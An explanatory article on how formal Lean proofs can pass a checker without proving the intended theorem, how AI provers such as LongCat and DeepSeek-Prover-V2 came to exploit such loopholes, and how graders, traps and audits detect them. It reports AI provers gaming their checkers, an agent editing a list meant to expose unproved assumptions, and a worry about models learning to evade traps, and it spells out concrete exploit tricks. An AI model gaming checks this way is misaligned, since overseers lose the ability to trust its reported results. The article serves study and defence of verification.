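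The last trick replaces `theorem` with `unsafe def`. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and programmers sometimes need code that its logic can't justify, such as a function that may run forever. The keyword `unsafe` permits this. A proof is a piece of code like any other, so an author can write

```lean
unsafe def all_even (n : Nat) : IsEven n := all_even n
```

This "proves" that n is even by citing itself. Lean normally rejects such a definition because the recursion never ends. With `unsafe`, Lean skips the termination check, and `#print axioms` lists no axioms. The paper's demonstration for B3 is a longer circle, in which the main result calls a helper that calls the main result.

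Lean's kernel rejects any ordinary theorem that cites the unsafe definition `all_even`, so an author can't hide it in a lemma and has to make the main result itself unsafe. The trick therefore works only against a grader that accepts a definition where it should have required a theorem. The paper also mentions the keyword `partial`, but it is much less useful here because Lean requires evidence that the result type has an element, as it does for an opaque constant. For `IsEven 7`, that evidence would be a proof that 7 is even.

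### Problems that ask for an answer

B3 is a yes-or-no question, and its formal statement already contains the answer. Other problems ask the solver to find a number, a formula or a set, and then to prove that it is correct. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, an open collection of research problems stated in Lean, marks the place for the answer with `answer(sorry)`. One of its examples is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. This asks for the smallest number of colours that can colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. In Lean the problem reads

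```lean
theorem HadwigerNelsonProblem :
    UnitDistancePlaneGraph.chromaticNumber = answer(sorry) := by
  sorry
```

The left side is Lean's name for the unknown number. A prover can simply copy it into the slot:

```lean
theorem HadwigerNelsonProblem :
    UnitDistancePlaneGraph.chromaticNumber =
      answer(UnitDistancePlaneGraph.chromaticNumber) := by
  rfl
```

The theorem is now only that the number equals itself. The prover filled only the slots it was asked to fill, without changing a definition or adding an assumption, but the number of colours needed is still unknown. Google DeepMind gives a similar example, in which the question is which natural numbers satisfy a condition P and the "answer" is the set of natural numbers that satisfy P.

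An answer that only restates the question is still correct in the strict sense. If the true number is 6, then `UnitDistancePlaneGraph.chromaticNumber` equals 6, and Lean does not distinguish between the two expressions as answers. Google DeepMind's *FormalConjectures.Util.Answer*, the documentation for the answer slot, therefore separates the answer from the proof. Any proof that Lean accepts will do, but judging the answer is "a job for human mathematicians, not Lean alone".

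A rule about the form of the answer solves the easy cases. For a yes-or-no question the grader can accept only `True` or `False`, which rules out copying the whole question into the slot and proving that it is equivalent to itself. For the colouring problem it can require a written numeral. Sets and formulas are harder. Take this small problem:

```lean
theorem which_n : {n : ℕ | 3 ∣ 2 ^ n - 1} = answer(sorry) := by sorry
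```

The expected answer is the set of even numbers. A prover that copies the left side has clearly cheated. But a prover could also answer `{n : ℕ | 2 ^ n % 3 = 1}`, the numbers n for which 2ⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. This differs from the question and takes a line or two to prove, but it is barely more informative. A person can see that the prover stopped too early. It would be hard to write a rule that rejects this answer and still accepts every good one, because for some problems a condition on remainders is the right answer.

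Most benchmarks avoid the difficulty by writing the correct answer into the statement, as the B3 file does. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues call this convention "Easy Mode" and point out that it makes the task easier than the one human competitors face, so scores may exaggerate what provers can do. They released versions of two benchmarks in which the system has to find the answer first. These are fairer tests, but someone must again judge what the prover writes in the blank slot. For open problems, the answer can't be written into the statement because nobody knows it. By default, DeepMind's software treats an empty yes-or-no slot as `True`, so a prover can succeed only if the answer is yes.

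### Which changes can a reader notice?

A careful reader would catch some of these tricks by comparing the theorem with the original problem, but others leave the theorem's text unchanged.

| Change | Text of the theorem | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial theorem with the same name | Different | Reading the statement |
| `unsafe def` in place of `theorem` | Different keyword | Reading the first line |
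| `#exit` before the theorem | Same | Using the theorem from another file |
| Altered prerequisite | Same | Comparing each definition with the original |
| Name redirected by a namespace or `open` | Same | Comparing elaborated terms |
| Local instance | Same | Comparing elaborated terms |
| New notation | Same | Comparing elaborated terms |
| Question restated as the answer | Same outside the answer slot | Judging the answer |

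Someone who reads the whole file may also spot a fake instance or a strange definition. This is likely in a file of fifty lines but not in one of fifty thousand, where the reader would have to understand Lean's rules for names, instances and notation well enough to tell which of many harmless-looking lines matters.

Comparing the elaborator's output is more reliable. The requester keeps a *reference statement*, a separate copy of the theorem with every definition it uses, and compiles it without the submission. The elaborator turns both the reference and the submitted statement into terms in Lean's core language, which have no notation to misread and show every instance explicitly. For B3, the reference term contains `Nat.instDvdNat` where the submitted term contains `fake`, so the two differ.

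The comparison has to include every definition that the statement relies on, directly or through other definitions. In the `year` example, both terms contain the name `year`, so a program that compared only names would find them identical. A program that also compared the values of `year` would find the difference between 2025 and 15.

In Baliuka's discussion, Commelin suggested a simple version of this test, which is to restate the theorem in a trusted file and derive it from the submitted one. If the two theorems have the same meaning, this takes one line. If the derivation fails, the submitter has "more homework to do". For the fake instance in B3, the derivation fails at once because a `local` instance stops working outside its own file, so `∣` in the trusted file means real divisibility. Without `local`, importing the submission would also import the fake instance and change the meaning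 of `∣` in the trusted file. Imported notation can cause the same problem. Eric Wieser therefore proposed loading the submission from a separate Lean program and extracting the proof term directly, and Jason Rute suggested exporting the proof to a file, which contains kernel terms and no macros.

None of these comparisons can check the answer submitted in an answer slot, because the reference statement leaves that slot blank.

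## Which AI provers have done this, and what did training contribute?

The most direct evidence that training can teach a prover to cheat comes from Meituan. Its engineers found a loophole in LongCat's reward partway through training and compared two versions of the model, one that kept training with the loophole and one that continued without it.

### LongCat's sudden improvement

Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of LongCat's attempts that passed rose sharply, which *LongCat-Flash-Prover* calls suspicious. The reward depended only on whether the code compiled and the target theorem was unchanged, two tests from an existing open-source pipeline. The team investigated and found that the model had learned to pass both tests by tampering with the code around the theorem.

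The engineers added their syntax-tree comparison to the reward as a third test and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the model from step 100 of the original run with the model from step 96 of the repaired run by having both write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that pass | Loophole open (step 100) | Loophole closed (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
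| Compilation and the target test | 999 | 702 |
| Both of these and the syntax-tree test | 286 | 499 |

The first model solved 97.6% of the problems by the old tests but only 27.9% by the new one, because 713 of its 999 rewarded proofs, about 71%, contained something forbidden. The parser may have rejected a few legitimate proofs and missed some tricks, so the exact number is uncertain, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

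The model with the loophole also wrote far fewer genuine proofs, 286 against 499, after about the same amount of training. So it was cheating even on problems it could probably have solved.

Closing the loophole didn't stop the cheating at once. Of the 702 proofs by the repaired model that passed the old tests, 203 failed the new one. The choice of restart point may explain this. The pass rate was already rising sharply at step 80, so the repaired run probably began with a model that had started to cheat, and it had only sixteen steps to unlearn this.

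Other teams may have unknowingly rewarded the same tricks, because the faulty tests came from a public pipeline. Whether their models learned any of them depends partly on whether a trick ever appeared during training.

### How a rare trick takes over

Take a set of hard problems on which a model never finds a genuine proof, and suppose that one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that passes the checker. A training round with 100 problems and 32 attempts at each has 3,200 attempts, so the trick appears about three times. Only those three attempts earn a reward, so training makes the trick more likely. Suppose that each round triples the odds of the trick, which are the ratio of attempts that use it to attempts that don't:

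| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 7 | 69% |
| 8 | 87% |

The pass rate barely moves for the first few rounds, but a few rounds later the model cheats on nearly every problem. The factor of three is made up and real training is much noisier, but any steady factor above one gives a curve of this shape. This shape fits the sudden surge that Meituan saw.

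The training method can make this worse. Meituan adapted Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If one attempt in 32 passes, the average reward is 1/32, and the passing attempt is 31/32 above it. If 31 of the 32 pass, each of them is 1/32 above the average. A cheating proof that is the only one to pass on a hard problem therefore gets 31 times as much credit as a routine proof on an easy one.

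This still doesn't explain why LongCat gave up proofs it could have found. On a problem that a model proves in 30% of its attempts, genuine proofs are 300 times as common as our trick. If training strengthened both equally, that ratio would stay the same. A likely explanation is that a genuine proof mostly helps with similar problems, while the same fake instance earns a reward on every problem, so a model that learns the trick on hard problems also uses it on easy ones.

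Training can reward a trick only after the model has tried it, so a loophole may go unused for a long time. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion on the Lean users' forum, GasStationManager (2025) argues that a model that explores enough will find any flaw in its checker. The discussion was prompted by an obscure fault that Lean's own users don't seem to have known about.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing theorem

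The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025. The company said the model had solved 49 problems on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean, a large improvement on the previous record. A day later Wang Jingting, who had been trying the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, raised a doubt in Jiang's (2025) discussion thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* about two proofs in an appendix of the model's paper, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025). Both proofs used a tactic called `apply?`, and neither seemed to prove anything else of substance.

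People who are still writing a proof use `apply?` to search the library for theorems that might help with the current goal. It prints suggestions, and if none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a hidden `sorry` so that the author can carry on. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete.

One of the two printed proofs was for a 2005 problem about an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. If some a × b submatrix consists entirely of 1s, the solver has to show that ab ≤ n. This is the heart of the model's proof, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce it:

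```lean
calc
  a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
  _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat (n) := by apply?
  _ = n := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
```

The first line turns the number ab into a cardinal, a notion of size that also covers infinite sets, and back into a number. The last line does the same with n. The middle line is the inequality to be proved, ab ≤ n, and the model left it to `apply?`. The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

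Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the model's faulty proofs to a few lines. Kim Morrison shortened the example further:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, gave no error or warning for this apparent proof of `False`. Zhu worked out why:

1. `Type _` refers to a *universe level*, one of the numbered layers into which Lean sorts its types. This level doesn't occur in the theorem's statement, which is an error. The detour through cardinals in the Putnam proofs caused the same error.
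2. `apply?` finds no proof and inserts a special kind of `sorry`, which is meant for places where Lean has already reported an error. `apply?` hasn't reported one.
3. Lean now reaches the universe error. The message for it contains the special `sorry`, so Lean takes it to be a side effect of an earlier error and hides it.
4. The hidden error still stops Lean from processing the theorem. Lean never gets as far as adding `f` to the environment, which is also the point at which it would have warned about the `sorry`.

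Lean therefore reports no error or warning, even though the file defines no theorem. If a later line uses `f`, Lean reports an unknown identifier. The proof never reached the kernel, so Morrison classed the fault as a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug.

According to Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, the faulty proof passed in the editor, in an ordinary build and in lean4checker. Lean4checker rechecks the theorems in the environment, so it doesn't detect that one is missing. According to Rute's (2025) summary of the team's account, DeepSeek had apparently relied on the REPL alone, a program that passes code to Lean and returns Lean's messages.

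A grader has to confirm that the theorem exists. Morrison and Rob Lewis tried the short example in a program Lewis had written to mark students' homework. With Lean 4.9.0, the program reported that the submission didn't contain the declaration, and with Lean 4.15.0, that the proof contained `sorry`. Checking the axiom list isn't enough, because in a pre-release of Lean 4.19 a separate bug made `#print axioms` report that a similar missing theorem used no axioms.

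The form of the bug that DeepSeek's model had used had already disappeared in Lean 4.13.0, when the developers moved the universe check to a later stage. But Zhu found a variant that used the keyword `partial` and still worked in the then-current release. Two days later Morrison reported a fix, which went into Lean 4.20.0.

Lean users found at least three faulty proofs among those DeepSeek had claimed. These included the two for PutnamBench, both by the 7-billion-parameter model, and one for miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly competition problems. The miniF2F proof was the only one of DeepSeek's published solutions to that set that contained `apply?`. Zhu put its effect at 0.4% of the score on the validation half. Rute thought that the paper's results mostly held and that the paper needed a major edit, not a retraction.

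Training's contribution is less clear here than with LongCat. Rute was surprised that the model, having discovered a way to prove anything, didn't use it more. One reason may be that the model had to produce both `apply?` and a universe error in the same proof. Without the universe error, Lean 4.9.0 gave the usual warning.

It could also have done so by luck. DeepSeek's larger model had up to 8,192 attempts at each miniF2F problem, and one accepted attempt counts as a solution, so an accident can enter the results even if the model has learned nothing from it. The same pointless detour through cardinals appears in two unrelated Putnam problems, which is evidence against pure luck. Comparing how often the model wrote this detour before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training encouraged it.

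### An audit of the same model in 2026

The behavior appeared again when Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a new search method on three existing provers without retraining them. The usual method, plain sampling, generates many independent proofs of each problem. In their tree search, the model first suggests intermediate steps in ordinary language and writes a few complete proofs based on each. The program then concentrates on the steps that score well. Half of the possible score comes from a language model's rating of the step, and the other half from the share of the step's proofs that Lean accepts.

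Vamshi and Yang added `#print axioms` to every proof that compiled and compiled it again. They did this for all three provers on four sets of problems. Only DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model had accepted proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, and only on PutnamBench, where it attempted 659 problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
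| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were fake. Extra attempts increased the number of fake solutions at least as much as the number of genuine ones. Raising plain sampling from 32 to 128 attempts added one genuine solution and four fake ones. The counts are small and come from a single run, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

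Search could increase the number of fakes even without training, because an accepted fake raises the score of the step that led to it and the program returns to that step. Vamshi and Yang mention that their method might have this effect, but don't attribute their counts to it. At 128 attempts, the share of fakes was almost the same with and without the search, which suggests that the search mostly found more proofs of both kinds, real and fake.

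These experiments used Lean 4.15.0, in which the theorem does enter the environment and Lean gave the usual `sorry` warning for Morrison's short example. The Kimina Lean Server, which ran the proofs, also checks for unfinished proofs. In Jiang's thread, Marco Dos Santos had reported that the server marked one of DeepSeek's two printed proofs as incomplete. So it's unclear why the proofs in the 2026 experiment got through.

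The paper calls its audit "kernel-level", but the audit consists of reading axiom lists, so it would miss a fake instance or an altered definition. The clean result for the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, shows that their accepted proofs didn't depend on `sorry`, but not whether they used any of the tricks that LongCat learned.

### Did the models know?

Rute suggested that the model in the DeepSeek case might have mistaken the faulty line for a legitimate step. The people discussing the case hadn't seen the model's reasoning.

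The miniF2F proof fits this explanation well. The problem follows from the standard result that the average of m nonnegative numbers is at least the m-th root of their product. The model stated this as a lemma and wrote the root as a power with exponent 1/m. In GasStationManager's discussion, Zhu pointed out that in Lean this 1/m is division of natural numbers, which rounds 1/2 down to 0. For two numbers, the lemma therefore becomes the claim that their average is at least 1, which is false when both are 0. The model seems to have tried to use the standard result, written it down wrongly, and then used a search tool that couldn't find it.

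The cardinals in the Putnam proofs are harder to explain as honest mistakes, because they add nothing to the argument and are exactly what triggered the bug. But reward can make an accidental trick common without the model planning it, as in the example of the trick that starts at one attempt in 1,000. The model also wrote similar attempts for some miniF2F and physics problems, but none passed. This looks like a habit carried over from elsewhere, although failed deliberate attempts would look the same.

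The names `cheat_axiom` and `fake` would be strong evidence of intent if LongCat had chosen them, but Meituan's team probably wrote those demonstrations for its paper. The behavior of the agent in the MIP\* = RE project is harder to explain as innocent, because it edited a list meant to expose unproved assumptions. Still, programmers often update a test's expected output after changing the code, and the agent may have been imitating that practice.

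Knowing whether a model intended to cheat would help predict what it might do elsewhere. It matters less for designing the reward, since rewarding worthless proofs that pass the checker will produce more of them either way.

### Stricter rewards

The obvious remedy is to put the strictest available check inside the reward, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend. LongCat shows that this can work. The main drawback is time, because training requires Lean to check enormous numbers of proofs. As a compromise, Rute proposed using a fast checker in the training loop and a slower, more thorough one to recheck occasional samples and every result that a team publishes.

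Most problem files state the target theorem with `sorry` as its proof, so a prover could "prove" the target by citing that unfinished copy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest stating problems with the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which has Lean check the statement without letting proofs cite it.

People disagree about how well stricter checking can prevent cheating. GasStationManager expects a constant arms race, because current training rewards a model for breaking the checker and nobody is notified when it succeeds. Rute replied that the part of the system that has to be right can be very small and heavily inspected, with independent programs to recheck its work. GasStationManager accepted that this might be enough for now, but added that some users also need to trust the compiler, which is far larger.

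The kernel bug of July 2026 shows that even the small part can have flaws, although a careful grader can rule out the kind of metaprogram needed to exploit the bug. Rute's programme looks like a sound way to make exploits rare and difficult, but it doesn't help a developer detect one that has got through.

### Traps

GasStationManager's answer to that problem was to plant false statements among the training problems. These statements have no valid proofs, so the checker must be faulty if it accepts a proof of one.

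False statements included as traps can reveal a trick long before the pass rate does. Suppose the 100 hard problems from the earlier example come with ten false ones, and the model makes 32 attempts at each. If it uses the trick equally often on true and false statements, the chance that at least one false statement passes is about 27% in the first round, when the trick has a frequency of 0.1%. By the time the frequency reaches 0.9%, the chance that at least one has passed is about 98%, while the pass rate still shows no noticeable change.

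The assumption about equal use is the weak point. Rute objected that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false, though it might try a statement that is less obviously wrong. A competition problem with one condition removed would therefore make a better trap than a claim that 7 is even. Whoever writes the trap must check that the statement is false in Lean, where division by zero gives zero and some strange-looking statements are true.

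In a variant of this test, the trainer doesn't need to know which statements are false. The trainer includes both a statement and its negation, and flags cheating if the model "proves" both. This works for open problems too, but it is less sensitive. Suppose the model uses the trick in one of every 1,000 attempts and gets 32 attempts at each statement. If it can honestly prove one of the two, the trick only has to appear in its attempts at the other, which has about a 3% chance of happening. If it can prove neither honestly, the trick has to appear for both, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

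### An honest way to fail

A prover that is rewarded only for submitting a proof must cheat to earn a reward on a false statement. Public problem sets contain some false statements by accident, and training sets that language models have translated into Lean probably do too.

One remedy is to let the model answer that a statement is unprovable. Ideally, the model would prove the negation, which Lean can check like any other theorem. A bare "unprovable" is riskier, because Lean can't check it and a model could give it for every hard problem. The trainer could set the reward for this answer at 0.1, compared with 1 for a proof, so that a model does better to attempt any problem it has more than a 10% chance of proving. But a trick that passes the checker would still get the full reward of 1.

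### A second model as reviewer

GasStationManager also proposed having another language model read each accepted proof, without access to Lean, and judge whether the argument is valid. The trainer would reward this reviewer for giving accurate probabilities. For example, a reviewer that gives a proof a 90% chance of being valid could lose 0.01 points if the proof is valid and 0.81 if it isn't. Scoring the reviewer requires some proofs known for certain to be valid or invalid, and accepted "proofs" of false statements would provide some of the invalid ones.

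In May 2025 GasStationManager tested the reviewing part on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both picked out the `apply?` line in DeepSeek's miniF2F proof. But both also rejected a valid proof, accepted by Lean, that exactly 11 natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, because they couldn't follow its long chains of tactics. They did better on several other proofs. Newer models may well be better reviewers, but if a reviewer's verdict counted towards the reward, rejecting valid proofs would discourage the prover from writing them.

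### What happens after an alarm

Planting false statements to catch cheating can also select for models whose cheating it doesn't detect. Suppose ten training runs all discover the same trick. Seven of the resulting models use it on any statement, while three use it only on statements that look true. The planted statements expose the seven, and the developer discards them, but the other three still cheat undetected. GasStationManager raised this worry about models that evolve to avoid the traps, but admitted not knowing whether it was realistic, and the discussion offered no experiment on the question.

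The danger is greatest if the developer's only response is to discard or penalise the models it catches. Using the alarm to find and fix the flaw in the checker is safer, because the fix also removes the reward for models that avoided the traps. The developer can then resume training from a point before the trick spread. Meituan fixed its checker but went back only to step 80, and an earlier restart might have left fewer than 203 forbidden proofs.

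## What if the formal statement was wrong from the start?

Comparing a submission with a reference statement can show that the prover changed the theorem, but not that the reference was wrong from the start. A formal statement is a *misformalisation* if it differs in meaning from the informal statement it was meant to express. The mistake usually comes from whoever translated the problem into Lean, but sometimes from the mathematician who first stated the problem.

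### How a statement goes wrong

Lean's arithmetic is a common cause. There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean sets 2 − 3 = 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that this breaks in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 Lean problems at school and undergraduate level. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The solver has to show that M is a proper subset of N. This is true, because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, so M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout:

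```lean
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

When b is 1, 2 or 3, 4b is larger than b², so Lean computes 0 + 5. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which doesn't contain 2. This makes N a proper subset of M, so nobody can prove the theorem.

Division causes similar trouble. Another problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. In Lean's natural numbers, 1/2 rounds down to 0 and n/9 stays at 0 until n reaches 9, so the answer becomes 9. Dividing by zero gives 0 in Lean, even for real numbers, so the claim that 1/x is never 0 is false there. Lean users call such default values *junk values*. They do no harm if the author adds a condition such as x ≠ 0.

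A missing hypothesis can also make a theorem false. One competition problem is to prove that, given 997 points in the plane, the midpoints of all the pairs include at least 1,991 different points. An early formal version in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, didn't require the 997 points to be distinct, so they could all coincide and have only one midpoint.

Not every missing hypothesis is harmful, and the audit's main example is mistaken. It is a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The solver has to find a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at 0 and that T maps onto the range of T. The Lean version in ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, omits "finite-dimensional", which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call essential. But every subspace of a vector space has a complement, by the axiom of choice, and any complement of the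 null space works as U, so the Lean theorem is true and more general than the exercise.

Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect and make a problem trivial. This one is also from FormalMath:

```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : ∀ n, n ∣ a n :=
  absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

The original problem assumes the equation only for positive n, but the Lean version also assumes it for n = 0. In Mathlib the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the left side is an empty sum, which equals 0. The right side is 2⁰ = 1. The one-line proof uses only this contradiction, without any facts about divisibility.

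In a subtler case from CombiBench, N is the smallest period of an infinite repeating word. The translator expressed this by requiring that no number below N be a period. But shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period and the hypothesis can never hold. The audit includes a short proof, labeled as model-generated, that derives `False` this way. CombiBench has since fixed the statement.

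Some formal translations drop part of the problem. A 1983 Olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and a description of when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F keep only the inequality. A proof of the inequality alone is real mathematics, but it would not earn full marks in the competition.

Finally, the source may be wrong. ProverBench, DeepSeek's set of 325 problems, includes the claim that if integers x and y satisfy x² + y² − 1 = 4xy and u = y − 2x, then x + u√3 is a power of 2 + √3. The solution x = 1, y = 4 has u = 2, which gives 1 + 2√3, and this is not such a power. The correct expression, u + x√3, gives 2 + √3. The Lean version repeats the mistake and also omits the definition of u.

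### The audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Their audit includes versions of some of these sets that other teams corrected, ported or divided, so it covers thirteen collections with 10,318 problems, many of them repeats.

Their static checkers are metaprograms that examine each statement after elaboration. When the subtraction checker finds `a - b` between natural numbers, it runs three standard Lean tactics to try to prove b ≤ a from the theorem's hypotheses. If Lean succeeds, the subtraction is safe. Otherwise the checker issues a warning. For the sets M and N, Lean would have to prove 4b ≤ b² from only the hypothesis that b is positive, and it can't. Similar checkers try to prove that a divisor isn't zero or that a number under a square root isn't negative. The tactics find about 60%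 of the proofs that exist, so some warnings are false alarms.

Three other checkers look for faults that a machine can confirm. One searches for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Another tries to derive `False` from the hypotheses. The third reports axioms and uses of `sorry`.

| Benchmark | Collections | Problems | Findings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
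| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

The paper reports 399 certified faults in one passage, but its detailed counts add up to 398. Half of these, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. The paper describes all 398 as certified to be unprovable or vacuous, which doesn't fit the axioms. One of them correctly states that −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever a > −1. This axiom is still a loophole, but it isn't evidence of a wrong statement. Another 79 findings are counterexamples, and most of the rest are presumably contradictory hypotheses.

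The 4,833 findings are warnings, not errors, and a fault that appears in several versions of miniF2F is counted once for each. The figure for the full FormalMath set is easier to interpret, at 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. It includes only faults that a machine could prove, so the true rate is probably higher.

The team labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 of them real. They then tested whether language models could filter out the false warnings. GPT-5.2 classified 82% of the 55 correctly, but accepting every warning as real would have been correct for 76%. GPT-5.2 also dismissed seven of the 42 real faults, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that filtering ProverBench with the same model preserved every known real fault.

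Static checkers can't detect when a translation leaves out part of the original problem. To find such errors, the team gave language models the informal problem alongside its Lean statement for 92 problems from sources with known errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but about 70% of its reports were false alarms.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. The team corrected 20 problems whose certified faults made them unprovable, then gave both versions to two provers. Both provers scored zero on the originals. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so unprovable problems make provers look worse than they are. Statements that are too weak inflate scores, and pass rates fell when the team replaced ProofNet with a corrected version, though the paper gives no figures for this. The two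 effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound.

### Erdős problems proved in the wrong version

Misformalising a benchmark problem mostly distorts a score, because the solution is usually known, but misformalising an open problem can lead to a false report of a discovery. The best-known cases involve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left more than a thousand. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures contains Lean versions of many. Erdős sometimes wrote ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible reading, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). A problem's meaning can therefore change when it is written up for the website and again when it is translated into Lean.

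**Problem 124** is about sums of powers. Take some different whole numbers, each at least 3, subtract 1 from each, and add the reciprocals of the results. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. If the total is at least 1, is every sufficiently large integer a sum of distinct powers of the chosen numbers?

In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version to Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, and went to bed. By morning Aristotle had proved it. The easy version has a very short solution:

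1. List all the powers in order, including a 1 for each base. For 3, 4 and 7 the list is 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, ….
2. A known result, Brown's criterion, applies to lists that start with 1. If no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, every positive integer is a sum of entries, each used at most once.
3. Let t be the next entry. For a base d whose next unused power is D, the powers already listed add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1). Since D is at least t, this is at least (t − 1)/(d − 1).
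4. Adding these up over all the bases gives at least t − 1, because the reciprocals total at least 1. So t passes the test.

The argument works only with the 1s included, because without them the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts at 3 and fails the criterion immediately. In the conjecture that Erdős published with three co-authors in 1996, the bases must have no common factor, and the sums must also work without the lowest powers.

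People noticed the discrepancy within about a day. In Nguyễn's (2025) discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the statement before people got excited, and remarked on how short the proof was. Bloom replied that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who traced the difference to a hypothesis that Erdős had omitted. Alexeev wrote in a December 2025 blog post, *Formalization of Erdős problems*, that the 1996 version still appeared to be open.

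Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation that Aristotle exploited. According to Alexeev, however, Erdős himself had already altered the hypotheses when he restated the problem in two collections published in 1997. Aristotle answered a version of the problem that Erdős had published, though perhaps not the one he intended.

The Lean version of **Problem 480** had a typo that required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. People discovered the mistake when Aristotle found a counterexample that used n = 0 and one of Mathlib's junk values. Fan Chung and Ron Graham had already solved the intended problem, but Alexeev had not yet managed to get Aristotle to formalise their proof.

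**Problem 56** lacked a hypothesis. It concerns sets of integers from 1 to N in which no k + 1 members are pairwise coprime (no two share a factor greater than 1). Erdős conjectured that the multiples of the first k primes form the largest such set. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian disproved this in 1994 with a counterexample for k = 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their work, Aristotle found a counterexample with numbers as small as 2. For example, if N and k are both 2, the set {1, 2} qualifies because it has only two members, and it is larger than {2}, the set of multiples of 2 or 3 up to 2. Alexeev added the missing hypothesis, which keeps N from being too small, and formalised the 1994 counterexample, so the intended question has a checked answer.

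Later systems produced partial results more often than outright mistakes. A Google DeepMind agent attempted 353 formal Erdős statements and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed these results in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. The agent had settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138. In problem 741, the outcome depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for a second, while a third remained open.

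A variant of problem 138 can be true even if the answer to the main question is no. W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers 1 to N with two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The main question is whether the k-th root of W(k) grows without limit. *h1* (2026), a paper about a prover of the same name, reports a proof of a variant in which W(k)/2ᵏ grows without limit. If W(k) were k × 2ᵏ, that ratio would be k, so the variant would hold, but the k-th root would approach 2, so the answer to the main question would be no. The paper states exactly which variant its prover proved, and says that the prover proved two other conjectures only after their statements had been corrected.

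Repairing a statement first can lead to a real solution. An early formal version of Erdős Problem 728, which is about divisibility between factorials, did not capture the intent of the question. After a discussion on Bloom's site, contributors settled on a stricter version. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together proved a result of this stricter kind. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) calls Problem 728 the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by AI.

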